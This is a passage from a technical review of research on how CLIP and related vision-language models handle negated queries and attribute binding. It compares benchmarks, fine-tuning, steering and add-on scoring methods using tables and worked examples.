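| Negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Negated captions and multiple-choice sets | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

The second row is a control. Fine-tuning on ordinary captions, without added negation, raised recall on negated captions by 6.5 points. Adding negated captions to the training data raised it by only 3.3 more, although it nearly closed the gap between ordinary and negated queries. It helped more on multiple choice, where it beat the control by 12.6 points.

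Adding the multiple-choice sets to the training data gave the best multiple-choice score, but recall on ordinary captions was 4.6 points below the control's. On a set of videos, recall was 3.7 points below the original CLIP's.

### Correct images that count as wrong

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, by Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, criticizes NegBench for counting only one image as correct for each query. For example, one caption describes a clean, empty kitchen with no person in sight. COCO contains several such kitchens, but a model gets credit only for returning the one the caption came from. The others are false negatives, because they match the query but are labeled wrong.

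A second flaw is that a model can do well on the retrieval task by ignoring the denial. Each query also contains an ordinary caption, and few of the 5,000 images match that caption and also show the denied object. Pokhrel and colleagues deleted the denial from each query before passing it to CLIP. The share of queries with the right image in first place rose from 25.0% to 29.4%, close to the 30.4% for the original captions. Penalising images that seemed to show the denied object improved their method by only another 1.5 points.

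In *Know-Thy-Not*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) designed COCO-Confusion, a test that a model cannot do well on by ignoring the negation. For a query such as "a car is present but no traffic light", every image in the collection shows a car, and some also show a traffic light. The score is mean average precision, which is high when the correct images rank above the others.

A version of CLIP trained on other data scored 63.2. Removing the "traffic light" direction from the text vector raised this to 73.2, because plain CLIP ranks images with the denied object higher and the edit removes that bias. Also penalising images that matched "traffic light" raised the score to 82.8. The test can therefore distinguish methods that ignore the denied object from methods that reject it.

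### Asking a judge two questions

Sammani and colleagues replace NegBench's labels with a text-generating vision-language model that looks at each image CLIP returns. A language model first turns the query into two questions. For "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", they might be:

1. Does the image show a supermarket with a shopping cart? The answer should be yes.
2. Is there a cashier in the image? The answer should be no.

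The judge gets the second question only if it answers yes to the first, and an image counts as correct only if both answers are right. This removes the false negatives and works for any collection of images. The judges were Qwen3-VL models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

These are the largest judge's ratings of the top image for NegBench's queries. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on COCO captions and copies of those captions with the words reordered. The last column is the second number divided by the first.

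| Model | Image matches the scene (%) | Matches and lacks the denied object (%) | Share of matching images that lack it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.2 | 40.3 | 85 |
| ConCLIP | 47.2 | 41.6 | 88 |
| NegCLIP | 62.0 | 53.1 | 86 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on NegBench's training data | 49.9 | 43.8 | 88 |

Judging by the last column, NegCLIP's lead seems to have little to do with negation. Once NegCLIP has found a matching scene, it avoids the denied object about as often as plain CLIP does. It finds the scene more often, probably because it was fine-tuned on COCO captions and NegBench's photographs also come from COCO. Sammani and colleagues instead attribute the lead to NegCLIP's varied training examples, which contrast attributes and spatial relations as well as negation.

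### The collapse of ConCLIP

Singh and colleagues made ConCLIP specifically to handle negation. They fine-tuned CLIP on CC-Neg's pairs of true captions and false denials. ConCLIP picks the true caption 99.7% of the time, but it does about as well as guessing on NegBench's multiple-choice questions.

Alhamoud and colleagues found a likely reason when they plotted the text vectors for many objects, using 24 wordings for each object's presence and 24 for its absence. In plain CLIP, the vectors for "X" and "not X" overlapped. ConCLIP separated them, but it moved the vectors for all negated objects towards a single point, so "no dog" and "no car" became nearly the same query.

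If every negated caption in the training data is false, a model can easily lower its loss by moving all negated captions away from all images, without representing what is being negated. The CC-Neg test can't detect this because its negated captions are also false.

The collapse is obvious in searches, where ConCLIP returned pictures of a toilet for "a kitchen with no fridge". It still did as well as plain CLIP on NegBench's retrieval task, perhaps because those queries contain a full ordinary caption as well as the negation.

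### A direction for negation

To steer CLIP without retraining it, Sammani and colleagues looked for a direction in the text encoder that already represents negation, then moved the vectors of negated queries further along it.

They had a language model write a negated version of each of 4,000 COCO captions, with varied wording. At every layer, they recorded the end marker's vector and trained a linear probe to tell original captions from negated ones. The probes were at least 99% accurate by layer 4, where Quantmeyer and colleagues saw the effect of "no" move to later tokens, and were most accurate in the middle layers.

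A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. The weights themselves form a vector, which points in the direction that the probe associates with negation. Sammani and colleagues rescale it to length one, call it w, and replace the end marker's vector h with

$$h'=(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,w.$$

Here α sets the steering strength, from 0, which leaves h unchanged, to 1, which replaces it completely. The factor ‖h‖, the length of h, makes the added vector as long as the original, so α has the same relative effect on long and short vectors. The researchers used α = 0.13 and steered at every layer, each with its own w. Steering only the layers where the probe was most accurate made no notable difference.

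Suppose h is (10, 0) and w is (0, 1). Then h′ = 0.87 × (10, 0) + 0.13 × 10 × (0, 1) = (8.7, 1.3). The vector has turned by about 8.5 degrees towards w and is 12% shorter.

### Negation or negating words?

The probe may detect only that a caption contains a word such as "no" or "without". All the negated captions contain an expression like this and the originals generally don't, so a probe that recognised these expressions would score just as well. Varying the wording prevents the probe from relying on a single word, but it could still rely on a list of them.

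Double negatives could show whether the probe detects negating words or the sentence's meaning. The test prompts in *HANCLIP* (2026) include "It is not the case that {caption} never happens", which contains two negating expressions but doesn't deny the caption. If the probe labelled such sentences "negated", it would be detecting the words.

A probe that only classifies captions as negated or not also can't show whether the vector records what the caption denies. "A dog with no collar on the grass" and "a dog with a collar, but not on the grass" both count as negated, but a search system must be able to tell them apart.

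The same problem affects steering. At the last layer, w shifts "no fridge" and "no cashier" in the same direction, so it can't favour images without fridges for one query and images without cashiers for the other. Any such difference must come from how later layers process the edits made in earlier ones. A shared shift could still help, for example by favouring sparse scenes, which contain fewer objects of every kind. Steering only the last layer would show how much of the gain comes from a shared shift, and steering along random directions would show whether the gain depends on w.

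Some independent evidence suggests that the shift is shared across concepts and useful. *Similarity Is Not Logic* subtracted the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" and found that the resulting vectors for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. These vectors also tended to match images without the concept slightly better than images with it. The alignment was weaker for "without" than for "not", and weakest for "no".

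### Steering on simple queries

Sammani and colleagues tested steering by searching 25,000 COCO photographs with 900 short queries. Each query had at most two objects, attributes or actions and one negation. The table shows how often the top-ranked image passed both of the judge's questions.

| Method | Largest judge (%) | Middle judge (%) | Smallest judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.9 | 46.0 | 46.9 |
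| ConCLIP | 30.7 | 31.7 | 30.9 |
| NegCLIP | 46.0 | 47.7 | 48.1 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on 12 million examples | 53.1 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| CLIP with steering | 54.3 | 53.7 | 54.0 |

When the judges rated only the top image, steering clearly beat plain CLIP, by 7 to 9 points, and tied with the fine-tuned model. Steering scored 1.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model with the largest judge, or about 11 queries, but lower with the other two. That lead is smaller than the 2.8 points by which the judges' ratings of the fine-tuned model differ. When the judges rated the top five images, steering scored highest with all three. With the largest judge, an average of 53.3% of the five images passed, compared with 49.8% for the fine-tuned model and 44.9% for plain CLIP.

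The researchers chose α = 0.13 because it gave the highest accuracy for the top image, so the steering results may be slightly optimistic. Larger values gave worse results because they distort the rest of the query's meaning.

A further test used generated images of unusual scenes, such as a book not made of paper. CLIP with steering ranked a correct image first for 8 of 10 queries, plain CLIP for 6, and NegCLIP and the fine-tuned model for 5 each. Sammani and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on synthetic captions makes CLIP less robust on unfamiliar images, but NegCLIP and the fine-tuned model each scored only one query lower than plain CLIP.

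### Retraining the front layers

In Omni-NegCLIP, Xu tried to avoid ConCLIP's failure by training on both false and true negated captions, with a separate objective for each kind.

**Presence-based negation** denies something that is in the picture, so the caption is false. If I is the image, C its true caption and C′ the negated one, the central term of the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(I,C)}}{e^{s(I,C)}+e^{s(I,C')}},$$

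where s is CLIP's similarity score. The loss is small when the image matches the true caption much better than the false one. Two further terms resemble CLIP's ordinary training, with the false captions added to the wrong answers for each image.

**Absence-based negation** denies something that would fit the scene but isn't there, so both captions are true. Here the loss pulls the image towards both C and C′. To stop the two captions from becoming identical, it adds the penalty

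$$\max\big(0,\;s(C,C')+0.9\big),$$

which disappears only when the similarity between the captions falls to −0.9 or below.

Xu added the two objectives together and trained the first six of the text encoder's 12 layers, along with the final projection into the joint space. Xu chose these layers because the front layers learned negation best in Xu's layer-by-layer experiment. Xu thinks these layers are better at grammar, based on an earlier study of CLIP's text encoder.

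The results below are for ViT-B/32. NegRefCOCOg has two image regions per description, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. NegationCLIP is an earlier model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on true negated captions.

| Model | CC-Neg (%) | NegRefCOCOg (%) | Ordinary COCO retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.7 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| ConCLIP | 99.7 | 55.2 | 41.7 |
| NegationCLIP | 66.2 | 63.9 | 52.1 |
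| Omni-NegCLIP | 99.6 | 64.6 | 48.9 |

Omni-NegCLIP is the only one of these models that does well on both negation tests. Xu reports gains of up to 52.65% on CC-Neg and 12.50% on NegRefCOCOg, relative to CLIP's score. In percentage points, these gains are 34.3 and 7.3, both for ViT-B/16.

The CC-Neg score is weaker evidence than the gain on NegRefCOCOg, because Xu trained on 188,246 examples from the CC-Neg dataset and ConCLIP scores just as high. But the gain on NegRefCOCOg is small, with Omni-NegCLIP leading NegationCLIP by three of the 440 items. Xu also tried ten values for the penalty, and the one used, 0.9, scored best on those same items.

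When the loss omitted the term that pulls images towards true negated captions, accuracy on NegRefCOCOg fell to 54.8%, lower than plain CLIP and about the same as ConCLIP, while accuracy on CC-Neg stayed at 99.6%. So a model that learns negation only from false negated captions gets worse at recognising true ones, and CC-Neg doesn't detect the decline.

The case for training only the front layers is weaker, since training all 12 layers gave nearly the same results. The probe results show where negation is easiest to read, but that may not be where training changes it most effectively.

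### Adding a module to a frozen CLIP

*Not Just What's There*, by Xiao, Wu and colleagues, leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged and lowers an image's score if it matches something the query denies. Their add-on, CLIPGlasses, has two trained parts. The first, Lens, combines the outputs of the text encoder's first three layers with its final output and produces a vector for the denied object. For "no dog", it learns to reproduce CLIP's vector for "This image shows a dog". The second part, Frame, uses the query and the image to predict a number λ between 0 and 1. The new score is

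$$S=S_{\text{query}}-\lambda\,\max(S_{\text{denied}},0),$$

where $S_{\text{query}}$ is CLIP's usual score and $S_{\text{denied}}$ is the image's match with the denied object.

Suppose a user searches for "a kitchen with no fridge", and λ is 0.5. An image of a kitchen with a fridge scores 28 for the query and 26 for "fridge", so its new score is 28 − 13 = 15. An image of a kitchen without one scores 27 and 18, so its new score is 27 − 9 = 18. The correct image now ranks first, whereas it ranked second under CLIP's original score.

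Frame learned to vary λ with the wording. On average, λ was highest for "no", followed by "not any", "appears to be absent" and "may not be". A small classifier turns the correction off when the query contains no negation.

When trained on CC-Neg's 188,000 images, CLIPGlasses scored 96.6% on that dataset's test, slightly below ConCLIP. When trained on only 5,000 images from NegBench, it still scored 93.4%, while ConCLIP's method trained on the same images scored 65.9%.

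Xiao and colleagues emphasise that CLIPGlasses also generalises to new data better than ConCLIP. After training on CC-Neg, it answered 34.5% of NegBench's COCO multiple-choice questions correctly, while ConCLIP answered 25.7%. But they don't include plain CLIP in this comparison, and Alhamoud and colleagues found that it answered 39.2% correctly. Unless the two set-ups differ a great deal, CLIPGlasses did worse on these questions than plain CLIP.

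Other methods that leave CLIP unchanged do much better on the same questions, so the poor result doesn't come from the idea of penalising the denied object. *SpaceVLM* (2025) uses a language model to split the query into an affirmed and a denied part, then looks for images close to the first and outside the neighbourhood of the second. It scored 66.3% in the comparison by Pokhrel and colleagues. Their own method, which also splits the query and scores each caption independently of the other options, reached 70.3%. CLIP fine-tuned on NegBench's training data scored 54.2%.

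Both of these methods use a separate program to interpret "no", so CLIP only has to recognise objects. They are useful for search but provide no evidence that CLIP's text encoder represents negation correctly. CLIPGlasses has to extract the negated object from CLIP's own vectors, which is harder.

### Data, gains and side effects

| | Steering | Omni-NegCLIP | CLIPGlasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 captions and their negations, no images | 188,246 images with true and false captions, plus absence-based examples | 5,000 or 188,000 images with captions |
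| Change to CLIP's weights | None | Six text layers and the projection | None |
| Gain over plain CLIP | 44.9% → 54.3% on simple queries | 57.7% → 64.6% on NegRefCOCOg | None shown on NegBench's multiple-choice questions |
| Ordinary tasks | Not reported | COCO retrieval 40.9% → 48.9% | ImageNet accuracy 53.9% → 53.3% |

Steering needs by far the least data, but Sammani and colleagues report no results for it on ordinary queries. If a user steers only the queries that contain a negation, ordinary queries change only when a detector wrongly flags them. CLIPGlasses works this way, which explains why it hardly affects ImageNet accuracy. ConCLIP applies its changed weights to every query, and it lost 2.9 points on ImageNet in a test by Xiao and colleagues, who did not measure ordinary retrieval.

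Omni-NegCLIP also changes CLIP for every query, yet ordinary retrieval improved by 8 points. Negation training may not be the cause, because Alhamoud and colleagues got a 4-point gain on COCO by training on ordinary captions alone. Fine-tuning Omni-NegCLIP's six layers on the same images without negated captions would show whether learning negation makes ordinary retrieval worse.

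## Negation, word order and the limits of a single similarity score

CLIP scores how well a sentence matches an image with a single dot product between their vectors. If "dog" and "not dog" rank images in nearly the same order, the text encoder may not have captured the negation, or it may have captured it in a way that isn't reflected in the dot product. Either problem could also explain errors about word order or attributes, such as which of two objects is red.

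### How "not" moves the text vector

*Similarity Is Not Logic*, from July 2026, attributes the failure to the similarity score. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, changing "X" to "not X" moved the text vector by 31% of its length, so the two vectors still had a cosine similarity of about 0.95.

To test whether this shift points the right way, the researchers ranked images by their dot product with the shift alone and measured the AUC (area under the curve). Here, AUC is the probability that a random image without the object scores higher than a random image with it. The shift scored 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a reversed ranking gives 0.

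The full vector for "not X" scored only 0.12. Its dot product with an image is the score for "X" plus the shift's contribution. That contribution averaged −0.017 for images with the object and +0.008 for images without it. Suppose "dog" scores 0.27 on a picture with a dog and 0.20 on one without. Adding the average shifts gives "not dog" scores of 0.253 and 0.208, so the picture with the dog still ranks first.

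The researchers conclude that the text encoder represents negation but the dot product doesn't act on it. The representation is also weak. Part of the 0.70 is automatic because both vectors have length one, so any change to the "dog" vector turns it slightly away from "dog". When the component along the object's own vector was removed, the rest of the shift scored 0.65, higher than about 80% of random directions. Strengthening this part until it dominated the score raised the AUC for "not" from 0.12 to 0.66. This is still well below what the image vectors allow, since CLIP detects whether an object is present with an AUC of 0.88.

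The part of the text vector for "neither A nor B" scored about 0.18. This part favours images that contain the objects, so strengthening it can't help.

The shifts for different objects point in similar directions, but the part they share is of little use for ranking images. When the researchers ranked images for one object using the shift from another, again without the component along the object's vector, the AUC fell to 0.51.

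### Scoring each object separately

The paper's alternative, factored inference, uses CLIP only to detect objects and leaves words such as "no" and "or" to a separate program:

1. A language model splits the query into objects and records which ones the query denies.
2. CLIP scores each object separately. A fixed formula turns the score s into a probability, $p=1/(1+e^{-30(s-0.22)})$.
3. For a denied object, the program replaces p with 1 − p.
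4. It combines the probabilities. For "and", it uses the harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low. For "or", it uses a mean close to the larger value.
5. It raises or lowers CLIP's original score according to how far the result differs from a plain average of the objects' probabilities.

The last step keeps what the original score contains about style and setting. If $s_0$ is the original score, $p_{\text{logic}}$ the combined probability and $p_{\text{avg}}$ the plain average, the new score is

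$$s_0+\frac{1}{30}\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{logic}}}{1-p_{\text{logic}}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{avg}}}{1-p_{\text{avg}}}\right).$$

Here is an example with invented scores for the query "a beach without people":

| | Crowded beach | Empty beach |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's original score | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "beach" | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Probability of "people" | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Combined probability of a beach and no people | 0.42 | 0.79 |
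| Plain average of "beach" and "people" | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| New score | 0.23 | 0.30 |

The researchers tested the method on NegBench and on their own FACTOR-Bench, in which a model chooses between two captions that name the same objects. For a photograph with a car and no bicycle, the choice might be between "car or bicycle" and "car and bicycle". The third column below gives the best score among several fine-tuned versions of CLIP for each test, so the scores don't all come from one model.

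| Test | CLIP (%) | Best fine-tuned CLIP (%) | CLIP with factored inference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR-Bench (guessing gives 50%) | 58.3 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| NegBench multiple choice, COCO (guessing gives 25%) | 39.3 | 56.2 | 60.3 |
| Negated search, right image in top five | 48.0 | 67.1 | 50.8 |
| Ordinary search, right image in top five | 55.3 | 69.6 | 55.2 |

The FACTOR-Bench result uses ready-made splits of the captions, but having a language model split them lowered it by only 0.3 points. Accuracy was 90.4% when CLIP was good at detecting every object in the caption and 76.0% when it was poor at detecting at least one. The fine-tuned models did much better on negated searches, but they also did better on ordinary ones.

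These results don't show that the dot product is to blame, because the method would work just as well if the text encoder ignored "no" completely.

The algebra for a simple query such as "no dog" points to the text encoder instead. With one denied object, the new score is

$$s_{\text{no dog}}-2\,(s_{\text{dog}}-0.22)=(t_{\text{no dog}}-2\,t_{\text{dog}})\cdot v+0.44,$$

where v is the image vector and each t is a text vector. The constant doesn't affect the order of the images, so a dot product with a single text vector gives exactly the same ranking. Even the "dog" vector with its sign reversed would do, since ranking images by 1 − p alone gave an AUC of 0.89. For this kind of search, the dot product can do the job if the text encoder supplies the right vector.

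Combining several objects is different, because no single vector reproduces the harmonic mean. Factored inference helped most clearly on "or", raising accuracy on FACTOR-Bench from 42.0% to 90.7%, while the best fine-tuned CLIP reached 62.7%. But on "and", a fine-tuned CLIP with an ordinary dot product scored 96.0%, compared with 84.7% for factored inference.

### Which colour belongs to which object

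In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued that CLIP often treats a caption as a bag of words, an unordered collection in which "a red cube and a blue sphere" is the same as "a blue cube and a red sphere". Ordinary training does little to prevent this, since few batches contain two captions with the same words in a different order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made NegCLIP to correct the problem.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, asked whether the information is missing from CLIP's image and text vectors or is lost only when they are compared. They used artificial scenes with two objects. For each kind of object, such as cubes, they trained a linear probe to name its colour or other attribute from CLIP's final vector, with separate probes for image and text vectors. They tested the probes only on combinations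 of object and attribute that were absent from the training data.

| Dataset | Probe on image vectors (%) | Probe on text vectors (%) | CLIP picks the right caption over the swapped one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (coloured shapes) | 96 | 100 | 58 |
| PUG:SPARE (animals) | 95 | 100 | 50 |

A vector that only listed the two colours in a scene would let a probe reach about 50% accuracy, so guessing among the eight possible attributes, which gives about 12%, is too low a baseline. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to record which attributes were present but not which object had them. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Probes on CLIP did clearly better, so its vectors do contain the pairing of attributes with objects, although the margin for text is smaller than the margin over guessing.

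The information becomes harder to read from images as scenes get more crowded. With many objects, probe accuracy fell to about 60% for images but stayed above 80% for text. In another test, a classifier had to detect one red sphere among red cubes and green spheres. The red sphere adds no new colour or shape to the scene, yet the classifier was over 80% accurate with up to 35 objects.

Both vectors can contain the pairing without it affecting their dot product. Suppose the third coordinate of the image vector is 1 if the cube is red and the sphere blue, and −1 if the colours are swapped. The text encoder puts the same information in its fourth coordinate, and each vector has 0 where the other stores the pairing. A probe can read the pairing from either vector, but the dot product multiplies third by third and fourth by fourth, so the pairing has no effect on the score.

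A matrix that moves the text's fourth coordinate to the third would solve this problem. Koishigarina and colleagues learned such a matrix A and changed the score from $x\cdot y$ to $x\cdot Ay$, where x is the image vector and y the text vector. They trained A on true captions and copies with the attributes swapped, and left both encoders unchanged. Accuracy at choosing between the two captions rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. The cosine similarity between the weights of the image and text probes on CLEVR also rose, from 0.20 to 0.75.

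The matrix also helped on photographs. On a test of relations between objects, CLIP scored 63%, NegCLIP 81%, and a matrix trained on COCO 82%. A matrix trained on captioned web images still scored 78%, so familiarity with COCO explains little of the gain. Using a matrix slightly lowered accuracy at classifying pictures of single objects.

The new score is still a dot product of two vectors. For attributes, the problem is therefore that the two encoders store the pairing in different directions, not that the information is missing or that the score is a dot product.

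### The claim that no arrangement of vectors can work

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, make a stronger claim. They argue that even perfect encoders could not represent basic image content together with attributes, positions or negation. Their argument relies on four premises:

1. Each image and each text is a single vector of length one, and cosine similarity compares them.
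2. The vector for an image of two objects lies exactly midway between the vectors for the separate objects.
3. An attribute such as "red" adds the same small vector to any object it could equally well describe.
4. The vector for "not chair" is the exact opposite of the vector for a chair.

The second and third premises imply that a red car with a black ball has the same vector as a black car with a red ball, because both vectors are the sum of the same four parts. The fourth premise implies that "not chair" and "not penguin" are exactly as similar as "chair" and "penguin". Kang and colleagues object that the negated pair should be more similar, because many pictures fit both negations.

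The weakness is in the last three premises. Kang and colleagues start from reasonable requirements, such as that an image of a car and a ball must match "car" and "ball" better than "tree". They then choose the one vector that meets each requirement most strongly, although many others also meet it. Adding a small component that records which object is red would still leave "car" and "ball" matching better than "tree", and the probe results indicate that CLIP's image vectors contain such information.

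The same is true of negation. Suppose there are 101 evenly spaced concepts, so that any two have a cosine similarity of −0.01, and a new direction at right angles to all of them. If "not chair" lies halfway between this direction and the opposite of "chair", and "not penguin" is placed in the same way, the two have a similarity of about 0.5, as Kang and colleagues require. "Not chair" still scores −0.71 on a picture of a chair and slightly above zero on pictures of the other concepts.

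*SpaceVLM*, from November 2025, gives a shorter argument that no vector can separate pictures without cats from pictures with cats. If m pictures are at right angles to each other, their average score with a single vector can't exceed $1/\sqrt{m}$, which approaches zero as m grows. This bound is correct, but it shows only that pictures without cats can't all score well above zero. They can still all score near zero while pictures with cats score below zero, and a search needs only the right order.

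### Testing the argument on "a beach without people"

Kim and colleagues, who built the COCO-Confusion test, assume that each concept has its own direction, that these directions are all at right angles to each other, and that an image vector is a sum of the concepts the image shows. The amount of a concept in an image can be zero but never negative. A text vector can therefore reject images of people only if it has a negative amount of "people".

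The next table shows a test of this on four images. The coordinates stand for beach, people and everything else, and each of the last three columns uses a different text vector for the query.

| Image | Image vector | "People" counts in favour: (0.8, 0.6, 0) | "People" has no effect: (1, 0, 0) | "People" counts against: (0.8, −0.6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty beach | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
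| Crowded beach | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Rocky bay with a strip of empty beach | (0.3, 0, 0.95) | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Empty kitchen | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last text vector gives the empty beach a much higher score than the crowded one, so a suitable single vector exists even under these premises. A text vector with no component for people also ranks the empty beach first, because image vectors have length one and the people in the crowded picture therefore leave it with a smaller "beach" component.

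The rocky bay fits the query but ranks below the crowded beach in all three columns, because the dot product lets a large amount of beach outweigh the people. A heavier penalty for people would correct this case, but with any fixed weights, enough beach can still outweigh a small figure in the distance. A rule that requires both conditions, such as the harmonic mean, avoids this limit.

Kim and colleagues attribute the missing negative value to training, not to the lack of a suitable vector. Images that match "a beach without people" contain no people, so pulling the caption towards them never pushes its "people" coordinate below zero. But CLIP's loss also pushes each caption away from the other images in the batch, many of which show people. Kim and colleagues answer this objection only in part, arguing that training with especially confusing wrong answers teaches a general shift for all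 negated captions rather than the rejection of a particular object.

### Scoring a region instead of a point

*SpaceVLM* describes a query as a region of the joint space:

1. A language model splits "a beach without people" into "a photo of a beach" and "a photo of people", and CLIP encodes both.
2. Around each text vector, the method draws a cap that contains all directions with a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.90 to 0.95.
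3. The target region is the part of the beach cap that lies outside the people cap.
4. The method finds the direction at the centre of this region and ranks images by their dot product with it.

If θ is the angle between the text vectors $e_{\text{beach}}$ and $e_{\text{people}}$, and α is the angle from the centre of a cap to its edge, the central direction is

$$d=\frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)\,e_{\text{beach}}-\sin(\alpha-\theta/2)\,e_{\text{people}}}{\sin\theta}.$$

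With a threshold of 0.90, α is about 26 degrees. If θ is 40 degrees, d is 1.12 times the beach vector minus 0.16 times the people vector, and d is about 6 degrees further from the people vector than the beach vector is.

| Test | Without *SpaceVLM* (%) | With *SpaceVLM* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COCO multiple choice, right caption only denies something | 6.6 | 71.8 |
| The same on a second set of photographs | 3.0 | 84.2 |
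| Negated search on COCO, right image in top five | 47.9 | 55.1 |
| Choosing between two captions for a chest X-ray | 45.5 | 67.4 |
| Generating an image with the requested object and without the denied one | 27.3 | 59.7 |

All rows use CLIP except the X-ray test, which uses BiomedCLIP, a medical version. The method leaves the encoders unchanged, but the researchers fine-tuned the caption-splitting language model on small parts of two of the benchmark's datasets and tuned the threshold for each dataset.

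The region serves only to calculate d, and the final score is still a dot product with one vector. The large gains in the table are therefore evidence against the paper's claim that a single vector cannot represent negation.

Kang and colleagues change the score more thoroughly by calculating the similarity between every text token and every image patch, then training a small network to turn this grid into a score. On a test of where objects are, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 62.6%. A network that received only the two final vectors scored 25.4%, about the same as guessing. On NegBench's COCO questions, the best version of their method raised accuracy from 41.5% to only 48.6%. The grid helps most with position, perhaps because it preserves the layout of the patches. Position may be harder to recover from CLIP's final vectors than colour, which would fit CLIP's weak matching of pictures with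 written directions.

Steering and fine-tuning both improved CLIP's results on the simple negated queries in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, even though both keep the single dot product. This casts doubt on the premise that matching ordinary descriptions leaves a text vector no freedom to represent negation. But these gains could come from ignoring the negated object rather than favoring images without it. When *Similarity Is Not Logic* tested the same fine-tuned model on bare queries of the form "no X", its AUC was 0.13, against 0.11 for plain CLIP, so it still usually ranked images with the object above images without it.
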